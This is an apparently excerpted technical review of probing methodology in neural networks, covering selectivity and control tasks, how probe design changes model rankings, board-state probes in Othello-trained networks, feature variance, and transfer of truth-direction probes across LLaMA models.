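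Comparing models requires a separate untrained baseline for each, because a probe's accuracy on an untrained network depends on the network's width and design. Researchers who probe small networks trained on the board game Othello also use untrained baselines.

### Why selectivity is not a scale

Selectivity seems to offer a simple correction: subtract what the probe can do by itself, and compare models on the remainder. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a flaw in this. They tagged parts of speech with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and compared three ways of reading the tags. Two were ordinary probes, one linear and one with two layers. The third was a trained prompt, a series of learned vectors placed before the input so that GPT-2 itself predicts the tag as its next token. They ran each method on the trained model and on a copy with random weights,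 with these results in per cent:

| Method | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | Real task, random weights | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Two-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Trained prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

The prompt learns very little of the task itself. When GPT-2's weights were random, it scored 13.14 on the real task, hardly better than the 12.58 from always choosing the most common tag. Yet on the trained model it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which would normally suggest that it learns the most itself. Control accuracy depends partly on the model's weights, since replacing them with random ones lowered it for all three methods. For the prompt, it fell from 74.48 to 7.66.

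Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this, since one linear probe had a different control accuracy on each of three representations. Control accuracy was highest with random weights in Hewitt and Liang's ELMo comparison, but lowest with random weights in Li and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison. The likely reason is that the studies used different "untrained" baselines. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors under the random layers, while Li and colleagues reset every weight in the network.

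For a comparison between models, the consequence is easy to write down:

difference in selectivity = difference in accuracy − difference in control accuracy

ELMo's second layer has a selectivity 5.4 points higher than its first (−0.6 − (−6.0) = 5.4). Its probe was 0.6 points less accurate on part-of-speech tagging and 6.0 points less accurate on the control task, so the whole advantage comes from the control task. A model could raise its selectivity just by making words harder to identify, without changing what a probe can read about parts of speech.

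Selectivity also depends heavily on the probe's settings. Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe on ELMo's first layer to a weight matrix of rank 10, so it could use only ten directions in the hidden state. The probe's selectivity rose from 26.0 to 33.0, and its accuracy fell by 0.2. That 7-point change in selectivity is larger than the 5.4-point difference between the layers.

Zero selectivity also does not mean that a property is absent. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracked selectivity at 19 points during the training of two Pythia language models. Selectivity was negative at every point in both models on two grammatical tasks: predicting a word's distance from the word it depends on, and predicting its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The real labels depend on the rest of the sentence,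 while the control labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can easily identify. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the models were changing in a way that helped the probe. On many of the other tasks, control scores hardly changed, so the selectivity curve was almost the raw score curve shifted up or down.

Selectivity is therefore unsuitable for ranking models, and it is more useful to compare their real-task and control-task accuracies separately. If model A is more accurate than model B on the real task but no more accurate on the control task, easier memorisation is a poor explanation of A's lead. ELMo's first layer meets this condition when compared with the untrained network, since it is 0.9 points more accurate on the real task and 4.5 points less accurate on the control task. It is more accurate than ELMo's second layer on both tasks, so memorisation could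 explain that difference.

### Controls for other tasks

Control tasks remain standard advice, and Barez and colleagues recommend them in their survey. But a control task can detect only the shortcut that helps a probe predict its random labels. Random tags for words, for instance, would not reveal the majority-tense shortcut in Conneau and colleagues' task. Barez and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

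Some controls can't show how much a probe memorises. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses probes to sort the state of the evidence into three classes in models that answer questions from retrieved documents. With the real labels, the probes' accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models. With shuffled labels, it was between 0.326 and 0.341 for every model, close to the one in three expected from guessing. But shuffling the labels example by example leaves no rule that could carry over to new examples, so we should expect near-chance accuracy however much the probe can memorise. The check can catch some errors in the experiment, such as test examples leaking into the training data. It can't correct the ranking, because subtracting nearly the same number from every model's accuracy leaves the 13 in the same order, apart from ties.

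Preventing a probe from memorising its training items is sometimes better than measuring how much it memorises. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the characters in words, argues that control tasks don't suit its setting. It uses different words for training and testing, so memorising words can't help the probe. Wang and colleagues' results illustrate why a control task adds little after such a split. They also separated training and test items in their tasks about the frequencies of words and word sequences, and the control probes did worse than predicting the average. Selectivity was therefore higher than the score on the real task, but a correction for memorising shouldn't raise the score.

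Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed controls for a different shortcut. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out their reasoning on 25 sets of questions. They copied the hidden state at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. A linear probe had to predict this outcome from the hidden state alone. Hidden states from early in the reasoning produce correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting a token's position in the reasoning.

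They therefore attached the random labels to positions instead of words. In one control, every hidden state at a given position has the same random label, so the probe can predict the label only by recovering the position. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among the hidden states at each position. This keeps each position's success rate the same but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes.

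The average AUROC was 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen. The controls with one label per position reached 0.615 and 0.599, and the shuffled controls 0.552 and 0.532. Position thus explains only a small part of either score. It may matter more for the difference between the models, which falls from 0.040 to 0.024 after subtracting the position control, and to 0.021 after subtracting the shuffled one. Subtraction has all the problems described above, so these figures don't prove that position accounts for almost half of the gap, but they are a reason to treat the 0.040 with caution. The comparison is also weakened by taking the labels from each model's own answers. On average, 17 per cent of hidden states gave a correct answer in LLaMA and 28 per cent in Qwen, so the two sets of probes were tested on different problems.

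### When a different probe gives a different ranking

In theory, a ranking by usable information holds only for a stated family of probes. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) show how much this matters in practice in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*. They froze nine speech models trained on unlabelled recordings and trained two different probes (which they call probing heads) for each task. They compared the two resulting rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

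For transcribing LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, the correlation was 0.97. It was 0.66 for recognising what a speaker wants from a home assistant, 0.34 for recognising emotion and 0.15 for transcribing Basque. These correlations are rough because they are based on only nine models. The Basque correlation may be lowest because the second probe was much weaker than the first and got most words wrong, so it may have been unsuitable for comparing models. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the LibriSpeech correlation is unusually high because LibriSpeech is such a common benchmark and is often part of the models' training data.

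Emotion recognition is the most relevant case here because the first probe was linear. It averaged the hidden states over the recording and applied a weighted sum. The second probe was ECAPA-TDNN, a neural network with about 7 million parameters that can use the order of sounds. Four of the model families came in a large and a base version. The large version scored higher in all four families with the linear probe, but only in WavLM with ECAPA-TDNN. HuBERT Large, for example, scored 71.3 per cent to HuBERT Base's 67.5 with the linear probe, but 71.5 to 78.2 with ECAPA-TDNN.

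The layers that each probe used partly explain this. Both probes learned how much weight to give to each layer of the speech model. The linear probe relied on high layers, while ECAPA-TDNN spread its weights across low layers too. When Zaiem and colleagues forced ECAPA-TDNN to use the linear probe's layer weights on four of the models, its average accuracy fell from about 73 per cent to 68.6, close to the linear probe's 67.5. The linear probe gained nothing from ECAPA-TDNN's layer weights. So the low layers contained information about emotion that ECAPA-TDNN could use but the linear probe could not.

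Zaiem and colleagues argue for larger probes, partly because small ones favour large models. This is a good argument for building an emotion recogniser, but a less convincing one for finding out what the models encode, because a larger probe does more of the task itself. The linear probe scored 48.5 per cent and the larger ECAPA-TDNN probe 65.7 per cent when given a plain spectrogram (a record of the sound's energy at each frequency over time) instead of a model's hidden states. The speech models' average advantage over the spectrogram was about 19 points with the linear probe and 7 with ECAPA-TDNN. The linear probe ranks the models by what a weighted average over time can extract, and ECAPA-TDNN ranks them by what they add to a network that already recognises emotion fairly well, so neither gives the true ranking.

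Changing the probe design does not always change which model scores higher. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares a Transformer, the standard design for language models, with Mamba, an alternative design, on tasks that require tracking a changing state. In one comparison, a linear probe on the second layer scored 0.961 for the Transformer and 0.804 for Mamba. A probe with one hidden layer scored 0.969 for the Transformer and 0.852 for Mamba. The Transformer stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 0.157 to 0.117.

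The largest effect of probe design appears in a study of a reasoning model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to four-option multiple-choice questions from its hidden states while it was still writing out its reasoning. The best linear probe, which read one token at a time, was right 31.85 per cent of the time on average over the course of the reasoning. An attention probe, which reads all the tokens so far, learns how much weight to give each, and classifies the weighted combination, was right 87.98 per cent of the time. With random labels, the attention probe scored 28.24 per cent, close to chance.

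Boppana and colleagues explain the gap by where the information is. The model doesn't keep its current answer in the hidden state of every token, so a probe that reads an arbitrary token usually misses it. The attention probe can find the tokens that matter. A researcher with only the linear probe's result might have concluded that DeepSeek-R1 had not settled on an answer until late in its reasoning, and would have ranked it below any model that happens to repeat its answer at each token. (How much of the 87.98 a classifier could get from the text alone is a separate matter.)

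The comparison was not entirely even, because Boppana and colleagues trained the linear probe with settings they had chosen for the attention probe. Settings can greatly affect a probe's score. The same attention probe on the same model scored only 25.5 per cent with a learning rate one hundredth as large. They also trained attention probes on four smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and in two of these the probes scored poorly at many layers, with no clear pattern. They suspect that the probe training was unstable, in which case the low scores would reflect the probes and not the models.

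## Small models trained on board games and artificial features

If a probe scores badly on a released language model, researchers usually can't tell whether the model lacks the information or the probe missed it. They have a better chance with small networks they train themselves on a board game or an artificial task. They know the rules, so they can use a short program to compute the true state of the board after every move, and they can measure how well each network does its task. They can then check whether the network that does better also gets the higher probe score.

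### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, the best-known network of this kind, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can alter many squares.

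Othello-GPT is a small language model with eight layers and hidden states of 512 entries. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which already hold discs when the game starts. Each game is a list of these tokens in the order of play, and the model learns to predict the next token. Nothing in its input shows that the squares form a grid or that the discs have colours.

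Li and colleagues compared three networks of this design. One was trained on about 112,000 championship games between expert players, another on 20 million synthetic games made up of random legal moves, and the third was untrained. They measured how often each network's top prediction for the next move was illegal. For the network trained on synthetic games, the rate was only 0.01 per cent. Memorisation can't explain this, because another network trained on 20 million games that left out one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on ordinary games.

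They then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe reads the hidden state at the latest move and classifies its square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53 per cent of the time. The table gives the probes' accuracy at each network's best layer, in per cent. The non-linear probes have one hidden layer.

| Network | Illegal top predictions | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
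|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17 | 76.4 | 90.6 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.01 | 79.6 | 98.3 |

At every layer, both kinds of probe rank the three networks in the same order as their rates of legal predictions, but the sizes of the gaps don't match. The untrained network almost never finds a legal move, and the championship-trained network nearly always does. The championship-trained network's rate of illegal predictions is 88 percentage points lower, and its linear probe is 3.1 points more accurate. The synthetic-trained network's rate is a further 5 points lower, and its linear probe gains another 3.2 points. The linear scores alone therefore don't show that the first improvement in legal play is much larger than the second.

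How often a network predicts legal moves is also an incomplete measure of how well it has learned the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a finding by Vafa and colleagues that the championship-trained network sometimes predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board, where the same moves are legal. If an experimenter replaces even a small fraction of this network's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produces are invalid. The synthetic-trained network does not have this problem.

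Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can be nearly perfect on both legal moves and board probes while probably relying on memorised statistics. The championship-trained network is a slightly weak example, since 5.17 per cent of its top predictions are illegal and its best non-linear probe gets 9.4 per cent of squares wrong. It still shows that both scores can be high in a network that doesn't treat identical boards alike.

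### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues inferred from the poor linear scores that if the network represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network, trained on synthetic games, but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is.

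With black/white labels, their linear probes reached 75.0 per cent accuracy at the best layer. With mine/yours labels, they reached 99.6 per cent, slightly better than the 98.7 per cent of non-linear probes with black/white labels. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same effect in an eight-layer network they trained themselves, where changing the labels raised the best linear score from 75.8 to 99.5 per cent.

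The reason is the XOR problem from the theory of usable information. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t

If a network stores m and t, a linear probe can read either one, but no weighted sum of the two gives their product. A linear probe for black and white can still identify the empty squares, but it has to guess most of the colours. With 53 per cent of squares empty and half of the guesses right, it would score about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent. This rough estimate is close to what both Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues found.

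The mine/yours scheme also suits the task better because, as Hazineh and colleagues point out, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. Black and white were the natural labels to try first because those are the colors a person sees on the board.

A poor choice of labels could easily reverse a ranking. Suppose two networks both have the whole board right, but one encodes each square as black or white and the other encodes it as "mine" or "yours". Linear probes with black/white labels would put the first network about 25 points ahead, while probes with mine/yours labels would put the second ahead by a similar margin. Neither gap would reflect a difference in how much of the board the networks have worked out.

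In the original results, the non-linear probe did far better than the linear one on the synthetic-trained network, but hardly any better on the untrained one (74.6 against 73.3). The non-linear probe was therefore probably not computing the board itself, and the trained network probably encoded the board in a form that the linear probe couldn't read with those labels. A researcher who finds a similar pattern in a language model has a reason to try other labels before concluding that the model lacks the information. Finding the right ones may be much harder than in Othello, where there are few sensible ways to describe a square.

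The studies also report different figures where they should match. Using the same network and the same black/white labels, Li and colleagues got a best linear score of 79.6 per cent, and Nanda and colleagues got 75.0. That 4.6-point difference is larger than the 3.2-point difference between the championship-trained and synthetic-trained networks in the first study. Scores for linear probes on an untrained network differ even more, at 71 to 73 per cent in the first study and 34 to 37 in the second. The lower range is close to random guessing among three labels, and well below the 61.8 per cent that Nanda and colleagues got by always choosing each square's most common state at that point in the game. Their probes seem to have learned almost nothing from the untrained network. Ranking networks by scores from different papers could easily give the wrong order.

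### Do networks that play better get higher probe scores?

Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello networks with between one and eight layers on synthetic games. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head (the component that brings in information from earlier moves), chose legal moves 94.9 per cent of the time, and the best network did so 99.9 per cent of the time. Linear probes at the first layer scored about the same on networks with one, four and eight layers. In the eight-layer network, probe accuracy rose from 90.8 per cent at the first layer to 99.5 per cent at the sixth. Comparing the networks at their first layers would therefore show almost no difference, while comparing them at their best layers puts the deeper network ahead, as legal-move accuracy does.

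The one-layer network shows why a fairly high probe score needs careful interpretation. A probe can read the board from it about as accurately as from the first layer of a much deeper network, but when Hazineh and colleagues altered the one-layer network's hidden state, they found no sign that it uses this information to choose moves.

A network may not need the whole board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were often right at an earlier layer than the probes, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because few squares are still empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. Two networks could therefore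 be equally good at finding legal moves late in the game but differ in probe accuracy.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) varied the training signal instead of the depth. In ordinary training, a hidden state at one move also affects predictions at later moves, because later positions can access it through attention. Training on the errors at those later positions therefore teaches the network to store information that will be useful later. Rofin and colleagues blocked this signal in one six-layer Othello network, so that its hidden states learned only from the prediction of the next move. They call this "myopic" training. They compared the resulting network with a normally trained one of the same design.

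The myopic network was worse at predicting moves, and probes recovered much less of its board, so probe scores and move predictions rank the two networks the same way. The poorer board may not have caused the poorer moves, because myopic training can prevent a network from learning any calculation that has to prepare something at one position for use at another. The comparison also rests on a single training run of each kind. Rofin and colleagues scored their probes by the correlation between predicted and true values (−1, 0 or 1 for each square), so their scores are not comparable with the accuracies above.

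Their results on individual squares may help more in judging probe scores. They classed each occupied square in a position as useful if changing the owner of its disc would change which moves are legal, and as useless otherwise. In the normally trained network, probes did better on the useful squares at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

To find out why, the researchers retrained the network along the same path and measured how much each part of the training signal contributed to encoding each group of squares. The error on the next move helped the network encode useful squares, but its effect on useless ones was indistinguishable from zero (the 95 per cent interval ran from −4.69 to 2.74). The network learned to encode the useless squares partly from errors at later moves, and partly because it applies the same weights at every position. A square that is useless now may matter later,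 and what the network learns for the later position also affects how it encodes the current one.

An average over all 64 squares mixes squares that the next move depends on with squares that it doesn't. A network could gain several points on the second group without getting better at predicting the next move. If two networks differ in board accuracy, it would help to know how much of the difference comes from the first group. The same concern applies to a language model whose probe score averages facts it often needs with facts it hardly ever needs.

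In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer networks on ordinary Othello, on three variants, or on an equal mixture of two games. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, called DelFlank, the player removes the trapped discs from the board, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. The third has the ordinary rules, but the tokens stand for different squares.

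Since the number of legal moves varies between games, a simple error rate would not be a fair comparison. They therefore compared the network's probabilities Q with the true probabilities P of the next move, and with the uniform distribution U, which gives every move the same probability:

α = 1 − KL(P ‖ Q) / KL(P ‖ U)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so α is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than uniform guessing. On ordinary Othello, the network trained on that game alone scored 0.995, and the three trained on mixtures that included it scored 0.991 or 0.992. In all four games, the single-game network did slightly better than the mixed ones. Linear probes also scored lower on the mixed networks. The two rankings agree here too, but this is weak support for a general rule because the differences in α are at most 0.005, some are within the reported margins of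 error, and Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once.

Some sequences of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and DelFlank but lead to different boards. On these sequences, probes at the fifth layer of the network trained on both games predict the ordinary board with about 99 per cent accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67 per cent. The same DelFlank probes work well on random DelFlank games, though.

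A network can get this low score and still play well. DelFlank allows so many moves that a random DelFlank game soon includes one that is illegal in ordinary Othello. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 to be legal in both games at move 10. A long sequence that is legal in both is therefore almost certainly from ordinary Othello, and the best strategy is to predict the next move by ordinary Othello's rules. The network does this, and its DelFlank board becomes less accurate on inputs where that board would hardly ever help. If a researcher tested two models on such unusual inputs, one might score lower because it correctly ignored an unlikely interpretation.

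*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) covers the widest range of designs, but its results can't show whether ranking networks by probe accuracy matches ranking them by error rate. It compares seven architectures trained on Othello, from the small GPT-2 to versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. With the full synthetic dataset, fewer than 0.1 per cent of any network's predicted moves were illegal, so the networks were practically tied and their error rates can't confirm or contradict a ranking by probe accuracy. With less training data, the error rates differed, but the order changed with the amount of data. Of the networks without earlier language training, Flan-T5 made the most errors after 200,000 games (21.2 per cent) and the fewest after 2 million (7.7 per cent).

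Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that brings one network's final hidden states close to another's, then measured the average cosine similarity. They did not report probe accuracies for the squares. For networks trained on 20,000 synthetic games, the similarity was 93.1 per cent for GPT-2 and BART, but 74.2 per cent for LLaMA-2 and Mistral. LLaMA-2 and Mistral had almost the same error rates, 35.4 and 34.4 per cent, so similar performance did not guarantee especially similar hidden states.

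A finer measure of performance might separate networks that tie on their top predictions. When Yuan and Søgaard asked for two moves in a row, the error rates after full synthetic training ranged from 2.8 to 6.2 per cent. Another measure is the total probability a network gives to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues found that this total reached 7.1 per cent at move 58 for the synthetic-trained Othello-GPT, even though its top prediction is almost never illegal.

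Chess adds little to these comparisons so far. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network that has the same architecture as Othello-GPT and predicts legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. Linear probes can recover the board state from its activations. But this is only one chess network, and a difference between its probe score and an Othello network's would be weak evidence of which represents its game better, because a chess probe has to distinguish twelve kinds of piece and an Othello probe only two kinds of disc.

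### An easy feature and a hard one

A board game still leaves some doubt about what a network has to compute, because it may find legal moves by a shortcut. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed much of this doubt by training networks to output the properties they wanted to study. In their simplest experiment, the input is a list of 32 bits and the network has four layers and two outputs. The easy output is just the value of one bit, A. The hard one depends on four other bits:

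hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

This feature, which extends XOR to four bits, is 1 if an odd number of the four bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The remaining bits are irrelevant. After training, the network gave the right answer for both features on every example in a held-out test set.

Lampinen and colleagues then looked at the hidden state just before the outputs and measured how much of its variance each feature explains. To do this, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from the feature's value. The measure is

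variance explained = 1 − (variance left over after the prediction) / (total variance)

A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives the figures as over 50 per cent for the easy feature and around 5 per cent for the hard one.

This regression predicts the hidden state from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does, so the variance explained is not a measure of probe accuracy. At this layer, the network's own output for each feature is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, and it is always right on the test set. A linear probe with the same weights would therefore score 100 per cent on both features, even though one explains about ten times as much variance as the other.

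Suppose a hidden state has two entries, 3e and s, where e and s are independent features that are +1 or −1 equally often. The entries have variances of 9 and 1, so e explains 90 per cent of the total variance and s explains 10. A probe that checks the sign of the relevant entry still identifies each feature correctly every time. So a feature can have more variance in model A than in model B without A computing it better or a probe being more accurate on A.

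Variance can still affect a probe's score in practice. Suppose each of the two entries also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The same probe would then read e correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, but s only 84 per cent of the time. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect, because a probe needs larger weights to read a weak signal.

Reducing the hidden states to fewer dimensions can also produce the difference. A common method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions with the most variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions of one network's hidden states, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. It stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions. A researcher who used this method to give two models hidden states of equal width could remove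 a feature from one model's hidden states but not from the other's.

How much variance a feature explains also depends on details that have little to do with how well a network performs. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first tend to explain more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap between it and the easy feature narrowed, although the easy feature still explained more. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In Transformers that gave several answers in sequence, features that came earlier in the output generally explained more variance.

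Architecture can change which feature explains the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape did in ResNets, even though both kinds of network learned colour more easily. The ranking changed again when the images contained several objects and the networks had to report how these were related. A feature could therefore explain more variance in one released model than in another because of their architectures or the order and mix of their training data, even if both models compute it equally well.

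These results also make it harder to interpret methods that compare hidden states directly, without a probe. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether two networks place the same pairs of inputs close together or far apart. Some networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to one another than to networks trained only on easy features. Similarity scores like those of Yuan and Søgaard may have the same weakness. A high score could come mostly from a simple feature that explains a lot of variance, such as which squares players have already used, and two networks could score low even if they had learned the same things about the game.

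A low-variance feature can still be essential to the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answers about the hard feature, without changing its answers about the easy one, by shifting the hidden state along the hard feature's direction. This took a smaller shift than reversing the answers about the easy feature. In the later paper, they mention a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use a feature at every step even if no linear probe could read it. Such calculations are generally too slow for many practical uses, so the example shows what is possible but probably doesn't describe how trained networks work.

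Even in the untrained network, with its random weights, a probe could read the easy feature from the last hidden state with at least 98 per cent accuracy. A perfect score on that feature is therefore almost no evidence of what a network has learned. Two models could both score near 100 per cent on a property this close to the input even if only one had learned to output it.

In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained linear and non-linear classifiers on the hidden states of a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The two features matched the label equally often, so a classifier could have relied on either. The researchers then tested the classifiers on examples where the features disagreed. When both features were strong predictors of the label, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A truth probe could likewise rely on names that often go with true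 statements, even if the model also encodes truth. If those names account for more of the variance in model A's hidden states than in model B's, the two probes may rely on different properties, and their scores would not show which model encodes truth better.

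## Truth directions compared across language models

A truth probe often scores close to 100 per cent on new statements of the kind it was trained on. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's open models, had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out statements about animals. On the same network with random weights, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, so the high score depended on the model's trained weights and not on the probes alone. A better model can't score higher than 1.0, so researchers compare models by transfer, which means training a probe on one dataset of true and false statements and testing it on another.

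### Why the second dataset matters

Testing a probe on datasets it wasn't trained on also gives a better idea of what it has learned. Marks and Tegmark wrote the statements in each of their datasets from a template. One dataset has statements about cities, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and the correlation between their truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to them is 0.85. With "not" in the template, the correlation is −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detected only likely text would do well on the first dataset and worse than chance on the second. Marks and Tegmark saw roughly this pattern when they trained probes on likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims.

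Truth probes can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier non-linear truth probe for the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained it on statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, and it classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about science correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it scored 37 to 41 per cent. Adding the original science statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to only 53 to 60 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general.

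### LLaMA-2 at three sizes

The claim that truth probes transfer better in larger models comes from Marks and Tegmark's comparison of LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on statements about cities or numbers and tested them on other topics, negations and statements joined by "and" or "or". In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about Spanish vocabulary, whichever training method they used.

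Marks and Tegmark also plotted the hidden states for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction for both. Marks and Tegmark took this as another sign that larger models represent more general concepts.

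*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that mass-mean probes trained on city statements with and without "not" scored 0.96 on negated Spanish statements in the 13B model and 0.99 in the 70B model. Probes trained on "larger" and tested on "smaller" scored 0.07 and 0.55, respectively. This second gap is much bigger, but the 13B probe got almost every answer backwards, so reversing its answers would give 0.93. The 70B probe was close to guessing.

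### Same facts, different transfer

For example, suppose two models both correctly compute which of two numbers is larger and whether a statement comparing them is true. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let g be +1 if the first number is larger and −1 if the second is. Model A's hidden state is (3t, g) and model B's is (t, 3g).

In "larger" statements, t and g are always equal. A true statement gives (3, 1) in A and (1, 3) in B, and a false one gives the same numbers with minus signs. The mass-mean direction is the difference between the two averages, so it is (6, 2) for A and (2, 6) for B. In "smaller" statements, t and g have opposite signs, so a true statement gives (3, −1) in A and (1, −3) in B. The probes score it as follows:

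A: 6 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 16

B: 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16

A positive score means "true". The probe on A classifies every "smaller" statement correctly and the probe on B misclassifies all of them, so their transfer accuracies are 1.0 and 0.0, even though a linear probe could read t perfectly from either model. If the researcher trains each probe on both datasets together, g no longer correlates with truth. The directions become (6, 0) and (2, 0), and both probes score 1.0.

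Marks and Tegmark describe the same mechanism in general terms. They attribute the reversed separation in the 13B model to a feature that is prominent in the hidden states and correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. The 0.55 in the 70B model would be consistent with two features of about equal strength, which would make the probe's scores in the example zero. Marks and Tegmark also found that training on statements together with their opposites generally improved transfer, as expected from the example.

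The difference between models A and B is real, because truth is a more prominent feature in A. But Lampinen and colleagues showed in experiments that a feature's prominence can depend on what a network learned first or on its architecture, so prominence is a poor measure of how much a model knows.

### Negation in eight models

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* provides the strongest later support for the claim that truth directions emerge as models become more capable. It covers eight Llama models and six topics: animals, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish vocabulary. For each topic, the researchers trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, so both sets of statements relied on the same facts. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

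| Model | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The models' order follows their general ability more closely than their size, since the newer 8B model ties with the older 13B one. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, three linear probes and a non-linear one gave almost the same results. The study concludes that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes for the failure on negation.

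The trend is clear, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. An AUROC of 0.51 counts as a success, so four successes could be four good probes or four that barely beat guessing. An AUROC near 0 counts as a failure, even though the probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly, with the sign reversed. Model B in the example would fail this test even though it encodes truth linearly. The eight models are also four pairs, each with a base model and a further-trained version of it, so they provide less independent evidence than eight unrelated models would.

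### Layer, task and instructions

A capable model can fail the same test if the researcher probes the wrong layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were almost perfect on new city statements from layer 4 onwards, but on the negated versions their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and became high only in the middle layers.

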